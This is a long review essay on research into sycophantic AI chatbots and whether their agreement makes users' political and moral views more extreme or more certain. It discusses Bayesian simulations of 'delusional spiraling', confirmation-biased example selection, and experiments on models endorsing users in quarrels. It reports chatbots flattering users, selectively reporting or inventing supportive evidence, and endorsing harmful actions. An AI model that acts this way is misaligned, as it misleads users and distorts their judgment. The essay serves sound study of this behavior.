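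The rarity of backlash is good news for an assistant that presents both sides. For an agreeing assistant, it matters more how people respond to evidence for a view they already hold, and the same experiments give some indication. Among supporters of the death penalty, each report that it deters crime raised approval by only 0.015 points on a seven-point scale, while each opposing report lowered it by 0.33. In the minimum wage experiment, however, videos favoring a higher minimum wage raised supporters' ratings by about 0.35 points, according to the corrected estimates in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, even though supporters who saw no videos already averaged 6.3 out of 7. Videos against a higher minimum wage had no reliable effect on people who already opposed it.

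One-sided information can therefore make people more extreme, but it often doesn't. One possible explanation, from persuasive arguments theory, is that a supporting argument should have little effect on someone who already knows it. An assistant can draw on far more arguments than a few friends can, and choose ones that fit the user's concerns. This is a reason to expect a larger effect from an AI than from a fixed report or video, but the experiments on reports and videos cannot confirm it.

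### Do moral attitudes strengthen more easily?

Skitka and colleagues describe people with strong moral convictions as resistant to pressure. When an assistant agrees with these people, that resistance matters little, and how critically they judge support for their own side matters more.

*Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) used a two-wave survey experiment with US adults to test how moral conviction affects people's response to experts. The more a person saw an issue in moral terms, the more biased assimilation they showed, giving higher ratings to scientific findings and expert recommendations that supported their position. The study suggests that moral conviction may make people less critical of the information they receive. It found little sign that this affected their attitudes to science in general.

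If people treat a supportive assistant as they treat a supportive expert, those with strong moral convictions may be the least likely to question it. This is an inference about how they would judge the assistant's answers, and it doesn't imply that their attitudes would become more extreme. In the capital punishment experiments, people showed a strong bias in judging evidence, but their attitudes did not move further apart when researchers measured them properly.

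People with strong convictions may also have less room to change. Someone who has opposed abortion for 30 years has probably heard most of the arguments against it, stated the view many times and met plenty of people who share it, so an agreeing assistant would add little. Someone who has only begun to see an issue as a moral one may know few of the arguments. In Baron's experiments, agreement raised confidence most among people who had had little time to judge for themselves. An agreeing assistant might therefore help new moral convictions form more than it hardens old ones.

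## Could an agreeing AI mislead even a rational listener?

Most explanations of why agreement makes people more extreme involve some weakness in the listener, such as wanting to outdo friends or being less critical of evidence that supports their own view. But agreement can also be a good reason to become more confident. If a second doctor independently reaches the same diagnosis as the first, a sensible patient trusts it more.

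Bayes' rule gives the rational size of that increase. A person starts with the prior odds, which are the odds they gave the claim before the new evidence. They multiply these by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were right than if it were wrong. The result is the new odds.

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 50% chance that her view of assisted dying is right. She expects an assistant to agree with her 80% of the time if she is right and 40% of the time if she is wrong. Each agreeing reply is twice as likely if she is right, so it doubles the odds that she is right. Five agreeing replies raise those odds from 1 to 1 to 32 to 1, or about 97%.

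If the assistant agrees with everyone, it would have given Maria the same five replies even if she were wrong. The replies are therefore no evidence that she is right, and her confidence should still be 50%. She did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the assistant's replies depended on whether she was right.

If she suspects some flattery, her confidence should end up between these figures. Suppose she assumes that each reply independently has a 50% chance of being flattery, which agrees whether or not she is right. The chance of agreement is then 0.9 if she is right and 0.7 if she is wrong. Each agreeing reply multiplies her odds of being right by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so five of them bring her confidence to about 78%.

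This result depends on Maria treating the replies as independent. She might instead think that the assistant either always agrees or never flatters, with a 50% chance of each. Five agreeing replies would then raise her confidence only to about 57%, because they would also raise her estimate of the chance that the assistant always agrees from 50% to 86%.

### Examples that fit the guess

Batista and Griffiths applied this reasoning to the examples a chatbot offers. In their model, a person guesses how something works and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and draw its examples from the real world, which would eventually lead a Bayesian to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws examples that would be typical if the guess were right. The person mistakes them for a fair sample and grows more confident in the guess, even though their reasoning is unbiased.

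Suppose ten people each think theory A is 60% likely and theory B 40% likely. Six mention A to a sycophantic chatbot, and four mention B. After enough examples from the chatbot, the six are almost certain of A and the four of B. Their average confidence in A is still about 60%, so the group has learned nothing, but its members now firmly disagree.

Batista and Griffiths tested the model with a game based on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural guess is "numbers that go up by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

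To confirm someone's guess of "up by 2", the chatbot might show 8-10-12, which also fits the real rule. Suppose one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by 2. If the chatbot chose sequences at random, 8-10-12 would be ten times more likely under the guess than under the real rule, and a Bayesian should multiply the odds on the guess by ten. If the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fit the guess, the odds should not change.

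| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Without special instructions (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

About 30% of the people who saw random sequences found the rule, five times the rate among those who used the default chatbot. Seeing random sequences also made people much less confident, as it should have, since many of the sequences contradicted their guesses.

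The other differences in discovery are less certain. Contradicting people's guesses did not produce significantly more discoveries than confirming them. Batista and Griffiths also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent, but their margin for discovery was about 12 percentage points, which is wide when both rates are below 10%. Dropout was also uneven. In the random-sequence group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. If a similar share of the random-sequence group gave no final guess, and all of them would have failed, that group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

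In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show. Of these participants, 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate with the default chatbot. With about a hundred people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that praise did more harm than the default chatbot's choice of examples.

### A hundred rounds of agreement

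*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated much longer conversations. The simulated user is unsure about a single fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she has a 70% chance of saying so.

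The chatbot then looks at two news items, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. In an impartial round, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic round, it reports whatever most supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to invent something. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The user starts out 50% confident in a falsehood, and each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. Her confidence passes 99% once the reports supporting the falsehood outnumber the others by 12. Chandra and colleagues called this a catastrophic delusional spiral and counted how often it happened within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from none to constant.

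With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only one round in ten, and they happened in half of the conversations when it was always sycophantic. In the other half, users became confident of the truth, but with no better justification, because the outcome depended on which opinion they had voiced first.

Even constant sycophancy misled only half of the users in this work, and users who started out more confident of the truth were less likely to spiral. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* therefore overstates the result when it describes the work as proof that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed", however skeptical the user is at first.

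A chatbot that invented reports at random also misled people, but less often than a sycophantic one. Its inventions didn't depend on the user's opinion, so an early mistake didn't lead it to invent more support for that mistake.

Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true reports reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. When the user voices the false opinion, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two news items supports it, compared with 40% for an item picked at random. The chatbot can therefore mislead the user just by choosing which true item to report. With five items to choose from, the chance would rise to 92%, and a real assistant has far more than five.

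### A listener who expects flattery

The user in these simulations assigns zero probability to the chatbot being sycophantic, so she can never conclude that it is, however often it agrees with her. She applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but it is debatable whether someone who starts with that certainty is an ideal reasoner.

Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated an informed user. She initially treats every level of sycophancy as equally likely, and after each reply she revises her beliefs about both the chatbot and the vaccines. On average, informed users learned how sycophantic their chatbot was. When it was very sycophantic, they discounted its reports and stayed near 50%, so they neither adopted the false belief nor learned the truth.

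Informed users spiraled far less often. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the chart of their results goes up only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. Their risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of rounds were sycophantic. It declined once sycophantic rounds reached 60%, because such frequent agreement is easy to detect.

A chatbot can't systematically mislead a rational, informed user who correctly understands how it might behave, though she can still be unlucky. When she is 99% sure of something, she is wrong only one time in a hundred. So no more than about 1% of informed users can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they consider possible.

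Combining the two protections did not remove the risk. An informed user was more likely to spiral with a chatbot that selected true reports than with one that made up false ones. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder for the user to detect statistically.

*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) rebuilt the model and found a similar benefit from being informed. At a high level of sycophancy, being informed cut the share of deluded users from about 45% to effectively zero. Each user then talked to a friend who took her reports at face value. Informed users affected their friends' beliefs 85% to 95% as much as naive users did. This effect is measured against what the friend would have believed if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot, so a user who learned nothing, and had nothing useful to pass on, also counts as affecting her friend. Much of the effect may therefore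 come from friends missing useful information rather than gaining false beliefs.

These simulations keep the chatbot's sycophancy fixed. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which sycophancy grows as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured how people revised their estimates of an AI's accuracy as they watched it succeed and fail. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as an ideal Bayesian's would have. People may be similarly slow to work out that an assistant agrees too readily.

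Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic may not be enough to protect them from its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Warnings that it might validate them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably make them less sure they were in the right. Unlike the simulated user, these participants apparently did not discount a reply as soon as they distrusted its source.

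### From facts to morals

Maria's calculation about assisted dying depends on how often the assistant agrees with moral views that are right and how often it agrees with ones that are wrong. For factual questions she could estimate these rates from its record, but moral questions have no agreed answers to check it against, so her 0.8 and 0.4 are guesses. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths would add that there is no right answer for her to be 50% sure of.

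She can still test whether the assistant would agree with either side by opening a new conversation and arguing against assisted dying. If it agrees just as warmly, she knows that its agreement is no evidence of who is right.

Ayars and Nichols argue in *Rational learners and metaethics* that consensus among people can help show whether a moral claim is true universally or only relative to a culture or a person. Their experiments indicate that people use consensus this way. But consensus is stronger evidence when people reach the same view separately and could have disagreed. An assistant that agrees with both Maria and her opponents adds no evidence. If she counts its agreement anyway, she may come to feel that her view holds for everyone, which would bring it closer to a moral conviction without making it more extreme.

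Moral arguments also differ from news reports because Maria can judge for herself whether an argument is good, though she can't judge the ones the assistant leaves out. If each side has ten good arguments, an assistant could give her five for her view whether or not the case against it is stronger. Many moral disputes also depend partly on facts, such as whether patients feel pressured to die where assisted dying is legal. On those questions, selected reports could mislead her just as they misled the simulated users.

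Batista and Griffiths did not test political or social beliefs. They suggest that the effect could be weaker there, because people already hold firmer views, or stronger, because developers train chatbots to avoid giving offense on such subjects. Real assistants may also be less one-sided than the simulated ones. The chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested was measurably sycophantic, but it made people's choices less extreme on average.

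Even where the models apply, they predict that listeners will become more confident in their attitudes, not that those attitudes will become more extreme. Suppose Maria thinks assisted dying should be legal only for people with weeks to live, and answers 5 on the seven-point scale. If an assistant agrees with her, then by Bayes' rule she has reason to be more confident in that view, but no reason to move to 6. Her answer would become more extreme if she were reporting how sure she was that assisted dying is right at all, answering 5 when she was 60% sure and 7 when she was 97% sure. Baron's experiments suggest that confidence can make ratings more extreme in this way, but participants rated how attractive someone looked, and those ratings don't have conditions and exceptions as Maria's view does.

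## Do chatbots told to agree make political attitudes more extreme?

In the most direct test so far, chatbots told to agree made political attitudes slightly more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments in which Americans had brief conversations about political issues with chatbots that supported or challenged their views. The 1,083 people in the first experiment talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hedrih (2026) describes four groups in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate and affirm their perspective, and another with a chatbot instructed to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. A third discussed it with a default chatbot, and the control group chatted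 about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

According to Iyer, the agreeing chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and the abstract and Hedrih both report that it lowered certainty too. If these points are hundredths of the full attitude scale, 2.68 of them equal about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. The average would rise by about that much if one person in six moved one point further from neutral and nobody else moved. The effects might add up if someone had such conversations every week, or most of the effect might come from the first one. An experiment with one conversation per person can't distinguish these possibilities.

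Rathje and colleagues predicted that the default chatbot would also make attitudes more extreme, but it did not do so significantly. People in that group thought about gun control and put their views into words, just as those with the agreeing chatbot did. This suggests that thinking and talking alone do not explain the rise in extremity, although the default chatbot may also have raised objections that canceled their effect. The result also limits what the experiment implies about everyday use, since few people tell an assistant to affirm whatever they believe.

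The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5, and assigned 1,019 people to discuss abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The third added Claude and Gemini. Rathje and colleagues conclude from all three that conversations with agreeing chatbots make political attitudes more extreme and more certain.

### Facts or validation?

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested supporting facts and validation separately. Some agreeing chatbots gave supporting facts, while others only validated the user. The disagreeing chatbots either gave opposing facts or disagreed without giving any.

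When both chatbots gave facts, people who talked with the agreeing one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked with the disagreeing one. There was no difference when neither gave facts. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

Persuasive arguments theory predicts that a chatbot that only praises an opinion won't make it more extreme, because the praise gives the person no new reason to go further. But in Robert Baron's experiments, agreement alone did make opinions more extreme, perhaps because people were rating things like a dental chair, on which they had no firm opinion beforehand. Most adults already know what they think about abortion, so hearing one more voice agree may have little effect.

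Comparing agreeing and disagreeing chatbots also doesn't show which of them changed people's attitudes. The result would be the same if supporting facts had no effect and opposing facts made people more moderate. Iyer's figures suggest that both chatbots had an effect. Their effects on extremity differed by 4.96 points, and the agreeing chatbot accounted for 2.68 of those points, or just over half.

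Studies of written messages also suggest that supporting arguments can strengthen a view. Stanford (2025) describes three surveys by Willer and colleagues in which people read messages in favor of policies such as gun control, a carbon tax and a public smoking ban, while a control group read about something else. Messages written by AI were about as persuasive as those written by people, and the effects were strongest among people who already supported the policy. These readers had not stated a view to anyone or received any praise, so one-sided content evidently can strengthen an opinion without a conversation. In Guess and Coppock's experiments, such content strengthened opinions on the minimum wage but hardly changed them on the death penalty.

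*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested the effects of content and tone separately. Its subject was ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of picking one. Few people have strong feelings about it. Participants used an AI search tool that returned information either for or against it, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own.

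In that experiment, the slant did not depend on what the user already thought, so it measured how well AI can persuade people rather than how much it hardens views they already hold. But both the slant and the tone had less effect on people who had come across ranked-choice voting before. Nearly every American adult has come across the arguments about guns and abortion, which may be one reason the effects in Rathje's experiments were small.

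### An experiment in which agreement strengthened nothing

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports the opposite result from a similar design. The researchers had 1,968 people talk with GPT-4, an older model than any that Rathje used, about issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. They instructed GPT-4 to strengthen a view the participant had stated, to weaken it, or to have a non-political conversation. Attempts to weaken views made people less confident in them, and this effect was still present up to 21 days later. Attempts to strengthen views had no detectable effect.

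*AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, by Sevi and Mekik, appears to describe the same experiment. Each conversation had three rounds, and challenging people's views lowered their confidence by about 4 percentage points on average. In their paper, 1,293 people took part in both waves of the survey. If it is the same experiment, about a third of the original participants did not return, so the lasting effect was measured only in those who did.

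The researchers measured how certain people were of their attitudes, not how extreme those attitudes were. Their result therefore conflicts directly with only one part of Rathje and colleagues' findings, the 4.04-point rise in certainty.

Weakening a view should be easier than strengthening it. People tend to know the arguments for their own side better than those against it, so more of what an opposing chatbot tells them is new. People who start out confident also have more room to lose certainty than to gain it. Rathje's experiment is therefore puzzling, because the agreeing chatbot changed extremity slightly more than the disagreeing one did.

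### Measures that can miss a hardening of views

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also found that telling a chatbot to agree made no difference. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had people in the UK research climate change, immigration, criminal justice or COVID-19 policy. In one trial of 1,711 people, some used the default GPT-4o, while others used a version that was given their answers to ten political statements and told to be "as sycophantic as possible", appease them and treat them as experts.

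The main outcome was knowledge, measured by having participants rate 16 factual statements on each topic, half of them true. Researching the topics made people believe true statements more and false ones less, and the sycophantic instructions did not noticeably change that. This is fairly good evidence that an assistant can flatter people for a short research session without leaving them worse informed, but it provides little evidence about whether their political attitudes became more extreme.

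Luettgau and colleagues also asked how much people agreed with progressive and conservative opinions, but they analyzed the average change in each. If a sycophantic chatbot made progressives more progressive and conservatives more conservative, these changes would cancel out in the average, as Ruth's and Daniel's did. The trial also tested a chatbot told to argue for a randomly chosen side. This made no difference to the average either, but if the chatbot pushed half of the participants toward each side, the average could stay the same even if every participant changed their views.

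In the trial, Luettgau and colleagues counted a change in "extremism" when someone's answer crossed the center of the scale, which they set at 3.5. This rule doesn't measure whether attitudes became more extreme. The table applies it to some possible changes.

| Answer before and after | What happened | Counted as a change in extremism? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Mild agreement became the strongest possible | No |
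| 3 to 1 | Mild disagreement became the strongest possible | No |
| 5 to 3 | Mild agreement became equally mild disagreement | Yes |
| 4 to 3 | A neutral answer became mild disagreement | Yes |
| 4 to 5 | A neutral answer became mild agreement | No |

The last two rows differ because the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, not 3.5. The larger problem is that the rule counts people who change sides, while an agreeing chatbot would probably push people further in the direction they already lean. If it did, fewer people might change sides, so the measure could even fall as attitudes became more extreme. The result is therefore compatible with Rathje's.

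Averages cause a similar problem in an experiment on driverless cars. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss the subject with GPT-4o for about six minutes. The agreeing version emphasized the benefits and played down the concerns with supporters, and talked only about limitations and risks with skeptics. The other version gave everyone both sides. Half of the chatbots in each version also praised the user, while the rest kept a neutral tone.

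Attitudes did not change on average. But a pretest had found that 45% of people viewed driverless cars positively and 40% negatively, so if both sides had become more extreme by the same amount, the average would barely have changed. Sun and Wang also report how often the conversation "reinforced" a participant's position. With a neutral tone, the rate was 72.9% for the agreeing chatbot and 57.1% for the balanced one. With praise, the rates were 67.9% and 60.4%.

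These rates seem to support Rathje, but they count an attitude as reinforced if it stayed the same or became stronger. The average changes that Sun and Wang also report point the other way, at 0.34 and 0.40 points for the two agreeing chatbots and 0.45 for both balanced ones. The agreeing chatbots may have stopped some people from becoming more moderate without making anyone more extreme. With only about 56 people in each group, chance could also explain the differences.

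The participants' reactions suggest why plain agreement might influence people more than flattery. People found agreement less authentic than a balanced answer when the chatbot praised them, and some called it a "yes man", but they found agreement more authentic when its tone was neutral. One man whose chatbot agreed with him in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was making good points, not because of how it was programmed. In fact, its instructions were to take his side whatever he said.

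Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, avoided the problem with averages by measuring how far each person moved from the midpoint of a 100-point scale. Their 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, chose a political issue and wrote down their position. GPT-4.1 then played a member of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them over up to four exchanges. None of the other three groups differed reliably in extremity from the people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion.

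Each of those comparisons involved only about half of the participants. Averaging the estimates for the two agreeing chatbots and for the two disagreeing ones, with a small pilot group left out, suggests that people who had talked with an agreeing chatbot ended up about 1.6 points more extreme than people who had talked with a disagreeing one. This gap is roughly two and a half times its likely standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, although a comparison made after the results are known deserves less trust than one planned in advance. The gap is in the same direction as the one in Rathje's experiment and about a third of the size. The estimates from at least four weeks later show no sign of it.

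Kim's design also left little room for attitudes to become more extreme. Participants rated their agreement with a summary of their own opinion, which they had already checked and could edit, so most probably agreed strongly before the conversation began. Because everyone talked about politics with a chatbot that took a side, the experiment can't show whether agreement made people's views more extreme or disagreement made them less so.

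### Which differences could explain the conflict?

| Experiment | Topics | Model | What the agreeing chatbot had to do | Comparison | Attitude measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Gun control, abortion, immigration, healthcare | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Validate and affirm the user's perspective | Chat about pets, default chatbot, disagreeing chatbot | Extremity and certainty |
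| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Housing, immigration, economic policy and others | GPT-4 | Strengthen the user's stated view | Non-political chat, weakening chatbot | Certainty |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Climate, immigration, criminal justice, COVID-19 | GPT-4o | Appease the user and defer to their beliefs | Default chatbot | Average opinion and changes of side |
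| Sun and Wang | Driverless cars | GPT-4o | Argue only the user's side | Balanced chatbot | Average attitude and share "reinforced" |
| Kim and colleagues | An issue the user chose | GPT-4.1 | Agree, as a Democrat or a Republican | Disagreeing chatbot | Extremity |

The studies seem to disagree mostly because they used different measures. Only Rathje and Kim measured whether individual people moved further from neutral, and their results point in the same direction. Luettgau's trial and Sun and Wang's average could have missed even a fairly large change of this kind. The comparison condition also matters, because Luettgau compared a sycophantic chatbot with a default one, which may already tend to agree with the user.

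The conflicting results on certainty are harder to explain. Rathje found that an agreeing chatbot raised certainty by about 4 points, but the GPT-4 experiment found no increase. A shortage of participants probably doesn't explain this, because the GPT-4 experiment detected a fall of about 4 points. It should usually have detected a rise of the same size, unless many people started out too confident for their certainty to rise that far. Sevi and Mekik write that GPT-4 weakened confidence "more reliably" than it strengthened it, so there may have been a small increase that the experiment could not confirm.

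The comparison groups in the two experiments may differ more than they appear to. Rathje's control group talked about pets, and *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes its comparison as a non-political conversation. But Sevi and Mekik also write that the chatbot engaged neutrally with participants' views. If it did discuss those views, people in the comparison group also had to put them into words. Any increase in certainty from doing so would appear in both groups and cancel out, whereas in Rathje's experiment it would count toward the effect of the agreeing chatbot.

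Differences in topic are a less likely explanation for the conflicting results. Someone who has argued about gun control for years should be harder to influence than someone with a passing opinion on housing policy. If topic were the main reason, attitudes should have strengthened more in the GPT-4 experiment than in Rathje's study.

The instructions and the models could both have affected the results by changing the facts people heard. Rathje's third experiment suggests that an agreeing chatbot makes people more extreme mainly when it supplies supporting facts. In its three rounds of conversation, GPT-4 may have supplied fewer or less convincing facts than the newer models did. A chatbot might also push more noticeably when told to strengthen someone's view than when told to affirm it. Researchers could test these explanations by giving GPT-4 and a newer model the same instructions and counting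 the supporting facts in each conversation.

All of these experiments recorded what people said they thought, with nothing at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann instead studied choices with incentives attached, and found that a default chatbot made those choices less extreme on average. The experiments also differ in how long they followed people. GPT-4's weakening effect lasted for up to three weeks, but the increases that Rathje reports come from ratings made just before and after a short conversation, so they could fade by the next day.

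### Abortion and gun control as moral issues

Abortion and gun control are the closest these experiments come to testing moral attitudes, but the reported effects are averages over all participants, whether or not they saw the issue in moral terms. If half of the participants held their view as a moral conviction, the agreeing chatbot's average effect of 2.68 points could have come entirely from them or entirely from the other half, with the affected half becoming about 5.4 points more extreme. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure each participant's moral conviction and compare the effects.

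Supporting a policy is also different from making a moral judgment. A woman might support stricter gun laws because she thinks they would save lives, without seeing anything wrong with owning a gun. If a chatbot gives her statistics on shootings, she may support the laws more strongly while her moral attitude to gun ownership stays the same. Another person might think that abortion is wrong but that the law should allow it. Stronger support for legal abortion would not mean that this person had come to see abortion as less wrong.

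If attitudes become more extreme because of one-sided facts, agreeing chatbots should have the most influence on moral questions that depend on facts. Disputes over gun control involve many factual questions, such as whether background checks reduce murders. Other moral disputes depend much less on facts. Two people can agree on every detail of how an embryo develops and still disagree about whether it has a right to life. An assistant can support either person with principles, analogies and thought experiments, but these are neither facts nor validation, which are what Rathje's third experiment compared.

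Familiarity may matter as well. People have usually heard the arguments about abortion many times before they discuss it with an assistant. They may never have heard anyone debate the ethics of leaving all their money to one child or keeping a promise to someone who has died. If moral questions resemble ranked-choice voting in this respect, an assistant's choice of arguments could influence people more on such private questions than it did on abortion or gun control.

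## Do agreeing chatbots make people surer that they acted rightly?

People bring private moral questions to AI assistants, including questions about quarrels with friends and relatives. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a quarrel with a chatbot that took their side judged their own behavior more favorably and were less willing to make amends than people whose chatbot blamed them. The difference was larger than the ones Rathje found in political attitudes, but it is unclear how much came from the agreement and how much from the blame.

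### How often do models take the user's side?

Cheng and colleagues first gave 3,027 requests for personal advice to 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered these requests. An automatic grader sorted the models' answers by whether they explicitly endorsed what the user had done, explicitly did not endorse it, or took no clear position.

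The published article reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but this figure is a difference in percentage points. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the article's chart shows people affirming the actions 39% of the time, with the models between 38 and 55 points higher. Counts in Cheng and colleagues' October 2025 preprint put the models' average at about 87%. The models therefore affirmed users more than twice as often as people did, a larger difference than "49% more often" ordinarily means.

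But these percentages leave out answers that took no clear position, which made up 69% of the human answers and 57% to 86% of the AI answers, depending on the model. When every answer is counted, the models endorsed the user's actions 25% of the time on average, about twice the human rate of 12% but only 13 points higher. Criticism differed more, with people openly disapproving in 19% of their answers and the models in about 3%.

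The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average, and in 56% when they could answer at length. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of trash hanging from a tree. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

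The human figure for these posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts whose writers people had blamed, so any judge who sometimes disagreed with Reddit, for good reasons or bad, would score higher. A third test used more than 6,000 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or driving a relative away. Among answers that took a clear position, the models endorsed 47% of these actions on average, ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for a DeepSeek model.

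### The experiments on quarrels

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit forum. In one, a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier learns of a couple's pregnancy and cries for the rest of Christmas. Forum readers had blamed the person who shared the news, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version rewritten to blame them, using forum readers' arguments.

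Participants then rated how right or wrong their behavior was, from 1 to 7. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. Cheng and colleagues combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

In the second experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. To take part, they had to remember a quarrel very similar to an example the researchers gave, such as upsetting a sibling by not inviting them to a small party. The researchers told the agreeing chatbot to respond as someone who saw the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and told the other chatbot to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

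Both chatbots had instructions to be polite and empathic, and not to suggest an action unless the user asked about it. The blaming chatbot therefore would not normally tell users they should apologize unless they raised the idea. The table shows the average rating in the agreeing group minus the average in the blaming group.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How right the person's behavior was | +2.04 | +1.04 |
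| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they knew much more about what had happened than they had told the chatbot. In the imagined quarrels, a reply that sounded like a close friend had about the same effect on these two ratings as one that sounded like a machine. Cheng and colleagues found no personality trait or attitude to AI that reliably changed the effects in both experiments.

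The published article reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. The effects persisted after accounting for whether people thought a response came from an AI or a human. That fits Robert Baron's finding that a dentist's agreement could make patients' opinions more extreme, as fellow patients' agreement did. People also trusted the agreeing chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

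The agreeing chatbot also invited people to consider the other person's perspective much less often than the blaming one did, in fewer than 10% of its replies. Some of the effect may therefore have come from hearing, or not hearing, why the other person was upset. In Rathje's third experiment, one-sided facts affected political attitudes and validation alone did not, which fits this explanation. Cheng and colleagues did not set out to test it, and their experiments can't separate the effect of the missing perspective from the effect of the moral verdict.

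Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that users became less empathetic. The ratings in these two experiments concern making amends, which is a little different from empathy. A person can understand why their sister is hurt and still think the sister is the one who should apologize.

### What would a friend have said?

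Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), accepts that the experiments measure the effect of a more agreeable chatbot against a less agreeable one, but objects that they don't show whether people are worse off than they would have been without a chatbot. The comparison chatbot condemned the user, which few people's usual confidants would do. The human answers came from strangers and advice columnists, while someone who has quarreled with a sister might otherwise talk to a husband or a close friend. Tappin suggests that these confidants might take the user's side at least as readily as a chatbot does, but does not claim to know.

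The first part of this objection is hard to answer from the published numbers. In the experiment on real quarrels, the reported differences imply that people rated their behavior at about 4.2 after talking with the blaming chatbot and 5.2 after talking with the agreeing one. They gave no rating beforehand, so the agreeing chatbot could have caused all of that difference or none of it.

It is also unclear which group judged its own conduct more accurately. Cheng and colleagues chose kinds of quarrel in which reasonable people could support either side, and no independent judge decided who was at fault. Some people whose chatbot blamed them may have felt guilty about something they had every right to do. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that people misjudged themselves, because Reddit users had voted that the person was at fault in all four, though such a vote is only weak evidence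 of who was wrong.

Tappin compares the choice of alternative to a drug trial, in which doctors usually test a new drug against the existing treatment because patients would otherwise receive that. In a loneliness experiment the essay describes, people who talked with GPT-3 for 15 minutes became less lonely, but so did people who talked with an anonymous stranger online, by about the same amount. People who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not become less lonely. The chatbot looks more helpful than YouTube but about as helpful as the stranger, and the experiment did not compare it with an evening with friends.

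What chatbots replace may also change as more people use them. Tappin points out that the friend someone would once have called may now be busy with a chatbot. To find out what people give up to use chatbots, Tappin proposes methods from social media research, including time-use diaries and experiments in which people stop using a product for a while.

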